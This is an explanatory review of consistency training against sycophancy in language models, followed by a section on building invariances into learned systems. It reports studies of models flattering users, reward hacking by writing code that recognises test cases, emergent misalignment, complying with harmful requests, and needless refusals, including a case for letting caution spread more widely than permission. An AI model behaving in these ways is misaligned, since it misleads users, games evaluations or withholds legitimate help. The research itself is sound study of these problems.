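People tend to reward a language model for answers they like, which can teach it to agree with a user's mistaken view, a fault researchers call sycophancy. A model may correctly choose A in a multiple-choice question, then switch to B when the user adds "I believe the answer is B". The added sentence is a cue, meaning that it suggests an answer without giving evidence for it. Consistency training teaches the model to give the same answer with and without the cue. In effect, the developer treats adding the cue as a symmetry of the task.

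### One answer for two prompts

Training starts from pairs of prompts. The clean prompt contains only the question, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with the options 4 and 5. The wrapped prompt contains the same question and a cue, such as a remark that a maths expert usually picks 5. The simplest method has three steps:

1. Give the model the clean prompt and record its answer, y.
2. Give it the wrapped prompt and calculate how likely it is to produce y.
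3. Adjust its weights to make y more likely, and repeat with other pairs.

The loss for one pair is

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token yₜ of the recorded answer, after the prompt and the earlier tokens. If the answer is the single letter A and the model gives it a probability of 0.4 after the cue, the loss is 0.92. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.11.

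*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced this method, which we can call token matching. The training target is the model's own answer to a prompt without the bias, so nobody has to label the correct answers. Training against one kind of bias also reduced biased reasoning across eight others. But sometimes no prompt without the bias exists. For example, a model may favour whichever option comes first, and a multiple-choice question has to list its options in some order.

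Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added a method that works inside the model. A language model processes a prompt in layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation matching trains the model to have the same activations for both prompts:

loss = average over t and l of ‖h_θ,t,l(wrapped) − h_θ₀,t,l(clean)‖².

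Here h_θ,t,l is the list of activations at token t after layer l, θ is the current weights, and θ₀ is the weights before training. The clean activations stay fixed, so training can reduce the loss only by moving the wrapped ones towards them. If the two lists were (1, 3) and (1, 1), their squared distance would be 4.

The average covers only the text that both prompts end with. When the cue comes first, this shared text is the whole question. Irpan and colleagues found that training on all token positions made the model's behaviour diverge.

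Before training, the researchers tested whether matching activations could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on wrapped prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without this change. Overwriting only a single middle layer raised the figure to 65%.

### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues trained five models on questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer, then tested the models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user.

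| Model | Avoided sycophancy: before | Token matching | Activation matching | MMLU accuracy: before / token / activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0 / 61.6 / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9 / 78.7 / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9 / 66.0 / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4 / 82.3 / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3 / 89.1 / 87.8% |

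Token matching and activation matching both improved the Gemma models by 10 to 15 points, mostly without reducing accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve. Token matching improved it by about three points, while the gain from activation matching was within the margin of error and accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

Using the model's own answers as targets mattered. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic. Both consistency methods also made the models better at refusing disguised harmful requests, though they sometimes increased needless refusals too.

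### Influence without mention

The clean answer was written for a prompt with no cue, so it never mentions one. Token matching therefore also penalises the model for mentioning the cue, even when the cue still affects its answer. This matters for safety because developers read a model's written reasoning to find out what influenced its answer.

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. They looked only at cases where adding the cue had switched the answer to the suggested one, and found that both models mentioned the cue much less often after token matching.

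Their alternative, rate matching, constrains only the final choice. The model answers each prompt many times, which gives the rate p at which it picks the suggested option with the cue and the rate p_ref without it. Each answer to the wrapped prompt then earns the reward

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model picks the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without. An answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge, and they don't depend on what the model writes in its reasoning.

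Rate matching reduced sycophancy on new kinds of cue at least as much as token matching did. The models remained about as likely to mention most cues, although GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less. Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for token matching, but the model had to answer each of those 64 questions 256 times.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

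All these tests counted how often a model followed a wrong cue. But users are often right, and a model that ignores them loses a chance to correct its mistakes. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested whether the training is selective, meaning the model stops following wrong cues but still follows correct ones.

Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on the same 1,213 questions with four methods: token matching, activation matching, rate matching and attention matching. Attention is how each token draws on earlier ones, and attention matching trains the model to distribute its attention over the question the same way in both prompts. The table shows how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong suggestion. The "other cues" are five kinds absent from training, such as misleading worked examples.

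| Method | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| Token matching | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| Activation matching | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| Attention matching | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Rate matching | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

All four methods worked on the trained cue, and rate matching carried over best to the other cues. On Gemma, part of rate matching's lead came from an unrelated bias towards D. The model answered D to 54% of questions without a cue, so it would seem to resist suggestions of A, B or C.

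Gupta and colleagues then measured how often a correct cue led the model to the correct answer on questions it got wrong by itself. They counted a method as selective if this helpful influence fell by at most half as much as the harmful influence of wrong cues on questions the model knew. Instead, it fell 1.10 to 1.36 times as much in seven of the eight combinations of model and method. In the eighth, token matching on Llama, it fell 3.55 times as much because the harmful influence had barely changed.

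One reason is that the models followed correct cues more often to begin with, so that rate had more room to fall. After allowing for this, the training's effect was still not selective. For cues placed before the answer options, where the training worked best, the factor was at least 0.82 on every scale tested, including proportional change.

They also gave the same questions a correct cue in one test and a wrong cue in another. Before training, the models followed each cue on more than half the questions. Training reduced both rates by nearly the same amount, with differences between −2 and +7 percentage points. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it used questions that the models got wrong without help, and a model that doesn't know the answer often can't tell a correct suggestion from a wrong one. A model can reasonably be expected to keep its own answer when it is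 confident and consider the user's when it isn't, and the comparison between known and unknown questions tests that.

### Ignoring the cue minimises the loss

The training objective does not depend on whether the cue is right. Suppose the correct answer is B and the user suggests B, but without that cue a model gives A a probability of 50%, B 30%, and C and D 10% each. Token matching samples its target from these no-cue probabilities, so the target is A half the time and B only 30% of the time. The average loss is smallest when the model reproduces those probabilities exactly, even with the cue in the prompt. The activation loss is zero only when the cue doesn't change the activations that the loss covers, and the reward in rate matching is zero when the cue no longer changes how often the model picks the suggested option.

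How much a user's suggestion should change the model's probabilities depends on how reliable the user is. Suppose the user is right 80% of the time and, when wrong, picks each of the three incorrect options equally often. When the user suggests B, Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the probability of B by 0.8 and the others by 0.2/3, then rescale so that they add up to 1. B rises from 30% to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.047) = 84%, whereas consistency training would hold it at 30%.

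The true answer to the question is the same with and without the cue. This symmetry may not hold for the best answer an unsure model can give, because the cue can carry information that the model lacks.

In Gupta and colleagues' training data, the cue named the correct answer in 239 of 1,213 questions, or about 20%, compared with 25% for a random guess among four options. By the same calculation, a suggestion of B from a user who is right 20% of the time should lower the probability of B slightly, from 30% to 24%. Ignoring the cue was therefore close to the best policy on the training data, and it does much harm to accuracy only when users are right more often. In the 239 questions where the cue was correct, the target, which was the clean answer, contradicted it 144 times for Gemma and 114 times for Llama.

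Like the consistency penalty for image networks, these objectives can reward a model for giving the same answer to everything. Token matching prevents this by using fixed clean answers. Rate matching instead takes its reference rate from the model as it trains, and Gemma's answers collapsed to a single letter at five of the seven learning rates that Gupta and colleagues tried with this method.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a similar problem with pairs of political prompts. Rewarding a model only for an equal tone towards both sides taught it to hedge and refuse, while rewarding it only for equal helpfulness taught it to argue uncritically for whatever the prompt asked. Training with both rewards prevented both shortcuts.

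### The effect depends on where the cue sits

Gupta and colleagues placed every training cue before the question. In their test set, every method removed 80% to 100% of the harmful influence of cues in that position. When the cues came after the answer options, activation and attention matching removed only 14% to 28%. In a separate test with cues at the very end of the prompt, these two methods removed less than a tenth, and token matching made Llama worse than before training.

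Rate matching on Llama was the exception. Its benefit was 23 percentage points smaller just after the options than at the front, while the other methods' benefits on that model shrank by more than 80 points. When Gupta and colleagues compared only cues that the original Llama followed about equally often, activation matching still removed 82% of the harmful influence before the options and 17% after them, so stronger late cues don't explain the differences between positions.

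The order in which these models process text may explain much of this. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so a cue at the front changes how the model processes every word of the question. Activation and attention matching train the model to undo those changes. When the cue comes at the end, the question is processed as usual and this training has nothing there to undo, but the answer can still draw directly on the cue. The standard version of token matching in these experiments trained on the words of the prompt as well as the answer. On Gemma, a variant that trained only on the answer depended much less on position, even though all its training cues came first, which fits this explanation.

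Each position of the cue is in effect a different transformation of the prompt, and training on one position didn't guarantee that the method would work for the others. Training with cues in all four positions made token matching work for cues at the end of the prompt on both models, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the front.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside the models. In earlier work, the group had identified a circuit of a few attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) through which cues influence the answer. Training does not seem to have removed this circuit. Resetting its heads to the values they have without a cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

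The trained models therefore still used the circuit. To locate what training had changed, the researchers copied blocks of attention layers from the trained models into the originals. For activation and attention matching, copying either block before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying the block after it reproduced at most 8%. They suggest that training weakens the circuit's effect on the answer, partly by changing the circuit's input. This would also explain the lack of selectivity, since weakening one signal reduces the influence of correct and wrong cues together.

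The evidence comes from two small models that answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. Gupta and colleagues scored 27 prediction outcomes, of which 14 held. Their predictions that all methods would weaken correct cues held on both models. Their prediction that Llama's circuit would stay in use also held.

### Can training teach selectivity?

Gupta and colleagues tried to remedy this by changing the targets in two versions of token matching to account for the cue's correctness. One version drew its targets from probabilities updated by Bayes' rule, as in the calculation above. The other used the correct answers, keeping clean answers that were right, correcting wrong ones when the cue was right, and dropping the remaining questions. Both versions preserved more of the cue's helpful influence but removed less of its harmful influence, so neither was selective.

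Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off with evidence instead of a bare suggestion. They trained models to prefer keeping a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. On a fact-checking dataset, this made Llama 3.1 8B give in 33 points less often. It also made the model 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after reading a note with the relevant facts.

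Training on both behaviours together worked better. On the same dataset, the model gave in 26 points less often and used evidence slightly more. It improved on both measures on three of four datasets. Qwen3-8B rarely gave in to begin with, and joint training made it give in less on only one of the four. The trade-off is therefore common, but the Llama results show that it can be avoided.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had already argued for training models on both helpful and harmful persuasion, because real conversations contain both. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with cues that are equally likely to support correct and incorrect answers. Its reward penalises following a wrong cue but gives no credit just for agreeing with a right one. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way became more accurate when cues were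 misleading and kept its performance when they were right. The effect of training on claims about what most people think also carried over to appeals to authority. The important difference from consistency training is that someone has to know the correct answer to compute the reward.

Larger models show the same link between resisting users and resisting evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), four frontier models received suggestions from the user or from a source such as an expert or a textbook. In half the cases, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. A test that included only wrong suggestions from users would rate Opus far above Sonnet, but wouldn't measure how rarely Opus accepted a good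 correction.

Opus may simply have been more confident in its answers. To check, Shapira and colleagues compared each model's behaviour with and without instructions to avoid sycophancy. The instructions mentioned only the user, yet they also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The drop in sycophancy and the drop in willingness to accept these corrections were closely correlated, at 0.87. This supports a general link between the two behaviours, but because the test used instructions rather than consistency training, it doesn't show how strong the link would be after such training. Similarly, the debiasing instructions made models overlook relevant differences between groups.

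### Copying a bad reference answer

A consistent model gives the same answers it would give to a clean prompt, whether those answers are good or bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the model already has a fault. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 versions with known faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs.

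The researchers induced four faults in language models. The first was reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases. The second was emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on risky financial advice, leads to harmful behaviour more broadly. The third was reliance on a misleading pattern, such as a link between the word "ambiance" and a restaurant's rating. The fourth was sycophancy. The researchers trained models on conversations in which users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. A model could fit these conversations equally well by checking the answer or by agreeing with the user, and many of the models later confirmed wrong answers too.

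Token and activation matching, which Africa and Mani group as regularisation methods, had the largest effects. The table gives the average change in how often the fault appeared and the share of 20 runs in which it became less common.

| Fault | Token matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 points (95% of runs) | −55.2 points (100%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 points (95%) | −17.2 points (95%) |
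| Misleading pattern | −13.2 points (70%) | +9.5 points (30%) |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 points (35%) | +18.8 points (10%) |

The rise in sycophancy under token matching could be due to chance, but the rise under activation matching is unlikely to be. In the other five methods, the model generates its own training answers, for instance by revising a draft or choosing the best of several attempts. These methods had smaller effects in broadly the same directions. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of such runs, while emergent misalignment fell in 72%.

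Africa and Mani explain the difference by how stable a fault is. Training a model to respond consistently across versions of a prompt tends to remove a brittle fault, which appears in only some versions, but reinforces a stable one, which appears in nearly all of them. Their sycophantic models nearly always produced the same mixture of praise and agreement, while their reward-hacking models tried many different tricks. As a rough measure of stability, they compared the training answers that an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

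Some of the benefit, however, comes from retraining a model on its own output and not from consistency. When Africa and Mani trained each model on a single answer it had generated for each prompt, with no scoring or selection, reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points, while sycophancy hardly changed. Gupta and colleagues found that training Gemma on its own answers without any cues achieved two thirds of token matching's improvement on the trained cue, but the same control made cue following worse on Llama.

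The stability of a fault may also depend on the model. In exploratory tests of the five answer-generating methods on 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose instead of falling. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may carry out such strategies more coherently. They ran each of these conditions only once, so the reversal needs confirmation.

The effect of consistency training on sycophancy depended on the starting model. It raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, which had learned only to predict text. In the instruction-tuned versions, which had also learned to follow requests and give answers that people prefer, the average change was −0.2 points. Instruction tuning seems to have prevented the increase in sycophancy, though it made little difference to the other faults.

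These results are compatible with the improvements that Irpan and colleagues reported. Training a model to be perfectly consistent makes a fault as common with the cue as it is in the clean answers. If the fault appears in 5% of clean answers and 40% of answers with the cue, training lowers the second rate to 5%. If both rates are 60%, training changes neither, and the trained model is consistently sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the different results to their starting models, whose clean answers often already contained the fault. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose clean answers are usually sound, and had warned that the method could make a model consistently unsafe.

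Copying explains why a fault survives, but it doesn't fully explain why sycophancy increased. By the same arithmetic, the rate can rise only if the clean answers are worse than the cued ones, or if training has some additional effect. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt is a request for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion to agree with, so it isn't obvious what sycophantic behaviour the model would copy from the answer to that prompt. Africa and Mani say a complete causal explanation is still missing.

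### Newer training methods

Token matching trains a model on fixed answers to clean prompts, which may differ from anything it would write after seeing the cue. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, train it on its own current responses instead. The model being trained, called the student, answers the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy, the teacher, sees the clean prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. The training signal for token yₜ is

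δₜ = log π_student(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log π_teacher(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens).

If the student gave "C" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.1, δ is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes "C" less likely. If both gave "C" the same probability, δ is zero. The student therefore learns from its current mistakes, and the training signal changes as the student improves.

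The new method reduced the average rate of sycophantic answers across three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters from 15.4% to 8.1%, while token matching reduced it to 11.2%. The new method also did less damage to other abilities. GPT-OSS 20B lost 15 to 35 points on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions after sycophancy training with token matching, but stayed within about 7 points of its original scores with the new method.

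Han and colleagues also used the method to make models volunteer safety information. The teacher's prompt included a relevant fact, such as the danger of whole cherry tomatoes to toddlers, and the student's prompt did not. The student learned to respond as if its own prompt had included the fact. On topics outside the training data, two models did better with this method than with fine-tuning on fixed answers, and the third did about equally well with either.

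This method copies the reference behaviour better, and it leaves the choice of reference to the developer. Han and colleagues note that it fails if no prompt makes the teacher behave well. Their sycophancy tests used only wrong suggestions, so they don't show whether the student still accepts correct ones.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced attention matching and a second method that matches activity in the multi-layer perceptron, another part of each layer. Averaged over five models, attention matching cut the bias from a user's suggestion to 2% of its original level on kinds of cue outside the training data, and perceptron matching cut it to 19%. Both did substantially better than token matching. Attention matching did less well in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, which tested cues in varied positions, and the only model the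 two studies shared was Llama 3.1 8B. Attention matching's ranking therefore probably depends on the models and the test.

Gautam and colleagues also applied consistency training to new problems, including models that had learned harmful behaviour from a narrow set of examples. The models' developers had tried to confine the behaviour by adding a particular instruction to the prompt during that training. The models then behaved well without the instruction, but restoring or even paraphrasing it could bring the harmful behaviour back. Token matching trained the models to respond to the instruction as they responded without it, and the harmful behaviour dropped to nearly zero in three models. Copying the clean answers was appropriate here because those answers were good.

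A series of biographical facts about a notorious figure could also lead a model to adopt that figure's identity. Training with token matching on facts about one figure prevented this for 43 others. But none of the methods worked when the facts came after the question instead of before it, which agrees with what Gupta and colleagues found about the position of cues.

The choice of training target made the most difference when users repeatedly rejected a model's answers. Gemma 3 27B responds to this with increasingly distressed messages. Token matching almost eliminated these messages, while all three methods that match internal states made them more frequent. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from how the model's responses develop over the conversation, which matching how the model processes shared prompt text doesn't address.

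Fixing one fault sometimes made another worse. After the training that stopped the distressed messages, Gemma complied with 87% of harmful requests, up from 49%. The model had apparently learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is appropriate when a user rejects a good answer but not when the user is asking for something dangerous.

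## How should one choose which invariances to build in?

The training that calmed Gemma made it respond the same way to two kinds of pressure that call for different responses. Anyone who builds in an invariance risks the same mistake. To avoid it, a designer has to decide whether the transformation changes anything that matters, whether data can settle that question, how strictly to impose the symmetry, whether permission should apply as widely as caution, and how to test the result.

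### What does the right action depend on?

In the earlier example of a corridor with identical doors, one of them a fire exit, a mirrored camera image could arise in two ways. Either someone has mirrored the whole building, including the fire exit, or only the crate has moved. The mirrored waiting place is safe in the first case but may block the exit in the second, which is the case the robot actually faces. So the designer has to ask whether the mirrored action would still be right if the crate had been on the other side and everything else had stayed the same.

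Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, make this question precise. They suppose that each input starts in a standard form, such as an upright picture, and that transformations of two kinds then act on it. The label depends on one kind and not on the other. Let Γ(x) be the features that a network computes from an input x. The features are counterfactually invariant if

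Γ(x) = Γ(x′),

where x′ is what the input would have been if the harmless transformations had been different and everything else had been the same.

This is stronger than ordinary invariance, because the order of the transformations matters. Suppose that left–right mirroring is harmless but the label depends on quarter turns. Mirroring a picture and then turning it by 90 degrees gives a top-to-bottom flip of the picture that turning alone would give. A network that ignores only left–right flips of the final picture may treat these two pictures differently. Mouli and Ribeiro prove that the two kinds of invariance agree if the harmless transformations form a normal subgroup, meaning that doing any of the transformations, then a harmless one, then undoing the first always amounts to a harmless one.

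Adding top-to-bottom flips to the list of harmless transformations would satisfy the condition. But a left-to-right flip followed by a top-to-bottom flip is a half turn, so the network could no longer tell a picture from its upside-down copy. A designer who approves invariances one at a time also has to check the transformations they produce in combination.

Usually the designer doesn't know which transformations are harmless. Under standard learning, a network that has learned to label the sequence (A, B) as C won't necessarily give the unseen sequence (B, A) the same label. Mouli and Ribeiro instead have the designer list candidate symmetries, and training assumes all of them except those that the data contradict. They justify this by assuming that people vary only what matters when they collect data. If every photograph in a collection is upright, orientation probably doesn't affect the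 label.

In 12 image and sequence tasks, one method kept the symmetries that left the labels unchanged and dropped the others. Ordinary networks failed on transformations absent from training, and networks built to ignore every listed transformation failed when the label depended on one of them.

The default is reasonable for photographs of everyday objects but less so for hazards, because people also leave situations out of their data when they are dangerous. Nobody drives a test robot towards an unguarded stairwell, so the absence of stairwells from the data isn't evidence that they are unimportant.

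A learned system can also miss rare hazards that appear in the data. Mouli and Ribeiro control the preference for symmetry with a penalty, and choose the strongest penalty that keeps validation accuracy within 5% of the best. In the earlier orbit of 100 requests, one of them harmful, a system that always proceeds is 99% accurate. Full invariance would therefore pass this rule even if every harmful request were present and correctly labelled. It would still pass if four of the 100 requests were harmful.

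Weighting validation errors by severity, as in the earlier example, would help. A stricter rule would be to reject a symmetry after a single confirmed hazard that contradicts it, but the hazard has to appear in the data first. If it affects 1 situation in 10,000, the designer needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Under this rule, one mislabelled example could also lead the designer to reject a good symmetry. When hazards are possible, it seems safer to require a reason for the symmetry that doesn't come from the training data, such as a law of physics or a measurement of how the robot moves.

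### What can data settle?

Some methods learn how much symmetry to keep. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced one called Augerino. For rotations, it turns each input by random angles between −θ and θ and averages the network's predictions. Training adjusts θ together with the network's weights to minimise

prediction error − λθ²,

where the second term rewards a wider range of angles and λ sets the size of the reward.

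Widening the range does no harm until it makes inputs with different labels hard to tell apart. In one test, the network had to classify pictures by which video-game character they showed and whether it was upright or upside down. Each picture was tilted by up to 45 degrees from one of those positions. Augerino learned invariance to further turns of up to about 45 degrees, beyond which upright pictures start to look upside down. When the label was the angle of a rotated face, it learned no invariance. On digits rotated to every angle, it learned full rotational invariance and reached 98.9% accuracy.

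Benton and colleagues found that the choice of λ hardly mattered. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) disputes this. On partly rotated digits, Augerino had difficulty learning the right range, and the result depended on both λ and how the designer expressed the range. If the adjustable number is 1/θ instead of θ, rewarding larger values favours less invariance.

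A deeper limitation is that a method like Augerino, which rewards symmetry, can adopt a symmetry that its data never test. If a robot has met crates only on the left, nothing in its data contradicts mirror symmetry, so the method would adopt it without evidence.

Another method could treat the same gap in the opposite way. In *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026) let each layer of a network depart from symmetry by an amount adjusted during training. They prove that this amount settles at or below a limit set by the data's asymmetry, measured by comparing the data with a version spread evenly over all the transformations. If every crate is on the left, the data are very asymmetric, so the network is free to drop the symmetry even if it is true. The two methods can therefore disagree about mirror-image crates after training on the same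 data.

Besides their test for uneven coverage, Lawrence and colleagues test whether orientation helps to predict the label. They try to predict the label from orientation alone, then try again after rotating every example at random. On ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 categories, orientation alone gave 12.5% accuracy before the random rotation and 8.9% after it. For several properties of small molecules, the random rotation made little difference.

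This helps to explain why augmentation hurt on ModelNet40 but mostly didn't on the molecules. Whether the designer should care depends on what the system will meet:

| Training on ModelNet40 | Accuracy on objects in their usual orientations | Accuracy on randomly rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Without rotated copies | 78.1% | 16.9% |
| With rotated copies | 62.0% | 62.4% |

A designer who looked only at the first column of results would reject the symmetry, and the system would then fail on almost any object lying on its side.

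The same check works for text. Language models can learn to generate crystals from written lists of atoms, and the order of the list has no physical meaning. But a classifier could tell original lists from shuffled ones with 95% accuracy, which may explain why earlier researchers found that shuffling the lists made the generated crystals worse.

Both of Lawrence and colleagues' tests assume that the true answer respects the symmetry. They can help a designer predict whether imposing the symmetry will be useful if that assumption holds, but they can't show whether it does.

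### Hard, soft or local?

A designer can impose a symmetry everywhere by sharing weights, encourage it without enforcing it, or apply it only in some places.

Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, give a soft version that comes with a guarantee. Each layer is

symmetric part + γ × unconstrained part.

Training starts at γ = 1 and pushes γ towards zero. The push grows as long as γ stays above zero. If γ keeps oscillating or the push never fades, the data probably break the symmetry, and the designer can then let each layer keep some of its unconstrained part.

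At γ = 0, the network is exactly equivariant. Otherwise, the theorem limits the difference between transforming the input and transforming the output. For rotations, and for unconstrained parts that don't enlarge their inputs, the limit for a network of L layers is

2γL(M + γ)^(L−1) × the size of the input,

where γ is the largest value in any layer and M is the most that either part of a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. With ten layers, γ = 0.01 and M = 1, the mismatch is at most 22% of the input's size. With M = 2, the limit is 107 times the input's size, which guarantees nothing useful. A small γ therefore doesn't ensure near-symmetry in a deep network.

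A network with soft symmetry can still be much more accurate than a strictly symmetric one. On ModelNet40, Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues' strictly equivariant network classified 68% of objects correctly, whether the objects were aligned or rotated. Their relaxed version reached 90% on aligned objects, where it could use orientation, and 80% on rotated ones. The gain on rotated objects must have another cause, probably that the relaxed network is easier to train. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) describes methods that relax the symmetry early in training and restore it by the end, so the finished network keeps its symmetry guarantee.

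Local symmetry can mean that a gate switches the symmetry off in certain states, or that the symmetry covers only a limited range of transformations. Invariance over a limited range cannot hold exactly for every input. If a network's output never changed when an image was turned by 45 degrees, four such turns would also leave the output unchanged, so it would be the same for an image and its upside-down copy. Augerino's partial invariance therefore has to be approximate.

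| Form | What it guarantees | What a wrong symmetry costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | The matching output on every input | Errors that more data can't remove, and no warning on new inputs |
| Soft | At most a limit on the mismatch, which may be very loose | Little where the data show the exception, but unpredictable errors elsewhere |
| Local | The matching output wherever the symmetry is switched on | The same as hard symmetry wherever the designer or the gate misses an exception |

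Hard symmetry is best when independent evidence supports it, as with a robot's motion on a flat floor. Soft symmetry suits tasks where a small asymmetry changes the right action only slightly. Local symmetry, with exceptions written in by hand, is better where the exceptions are known and the right action changes abruptly, as at a fire exit. None of the three protects against an exception that nobody has thought of or recorded.

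### Should caution and permission spread equally?

An invariant system applies what it learns about one situation to the whole orbit, meaning all the transformed copies of that situation. If it learns that one is harmless, it treats the others as harmless too. A designer could instead let only hazards transfer, so that one hazardous situation makes the whole orbit suspect, but the system treats a situation as harmless only if it has learned that about the situation itself. The case for this rule below is an argument, not a published result.

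The argument depends on harm being much worse than needless refusal. Suppose again that it is 1,000 times as bad. Refusing is then better whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.1%. Suppose also that the designer is somewhat confident that an action is harmful in both of two situations or in neither.

Suppose 5% of untried situations are hazardous, so the system should refuse by default. It finds that one situation is harmless. If the designer is 90% sure that a second situation is like the first, the chance of harm in the second is 10% × 5% = 0.5%, which is still too high. The designer needs to be at least 98% sure, which lowers the chance to 0.1% or less, before letting the system act in the second situation too.

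Now suppose only 0.01% of untried situations are hazardous, so the system can proceed by default. It then finds a hazardous situation. Even if the designer is only 1% sure that a second situation is like the first, the chance of harm in the second is about 1%, ten times the 0.1% threshold. A confidence of about 0.1% is enough to justify caution in the second situation too.

The same symmetry can therefore be reliable enough to carry caution into a new situation but far too doubtful to carry permission. In the corridor, a robot that has learned to slow down for a wet-floor sign on the left should also slow down for one on the right. But if it has safely steered right around one crate, it should still check the floor before steering left around the next. Once the designer has strong independent evidence for the symmetry, it can carry permission too.

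The route-checking tool SceneChecker already pools hazards in a similar way. It treats an obstacle near one leg of a route as a hazard for every leg in the same group, unless it splits the group.

Treating a whole orbit as suspect because one situation in it is hazardous leads to needless refusals, and their number rises quickly with the size of the orbit. Suppose 1% of situations are hazardous, scattered independently. With orbits of two, about 2% of situations become suspect. This rises to 7.7% with orbits of eight and 63% with orbits of 100, although 99% of situations are still harmless. A weak resemblance is enough to spread caution, which is how a model comes to refuse a question about killing a frozen computer process.

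Two restrictions would reduce unnecessary caution. The system could extend caution only to situations one transformation away from a confirmed hazard, not through a long chain of rewordings. It could also drop that caution when it has evidence that the particular situation is safe, such as a reading from a floor sensor or the word "process" after "kill".

One-sided transfer also needs a cautious action that is safe throughout the orbit. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot, but not in front of a fire exit. Refusing to answer a medical question may do more harm than answering it. If neither choice is safe for every member of the orbit, the system has to tell the members apart.

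### Tests where the output must change

To test an invariance, the designer needs pairs of situations in which the output must stay the same and pairs in which it must change. The designer can find the second kind by analysing what the right action depends on. If the robot's waiting place depends on the fire exit, one pair should keep the corridor fixed and move the exit. If the designer can't think of any change that should alter the output, the analysis is probably incomplete.

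Both answers in a pair have to be right, since two matching wrong answers also count as consistent. Pairs where the changed feature shouldn't affect the answer need a separate score from pairs where it should. In a test with 900 pairs of the first kind and 100 of the second, a system that ignores the feature completely could score 90% overall. In tests of models trained to resist misleading cues, pairs with correct cues are the second kind, since the model should still use those cues.

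The tests should also include hazards and transformations held back from training. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) evaluates soft equivariance on "declared probes" and keeps these results separate from exact certification. This distinction matters because success on chosen inputs is weak evidence of success on other kinds of input.

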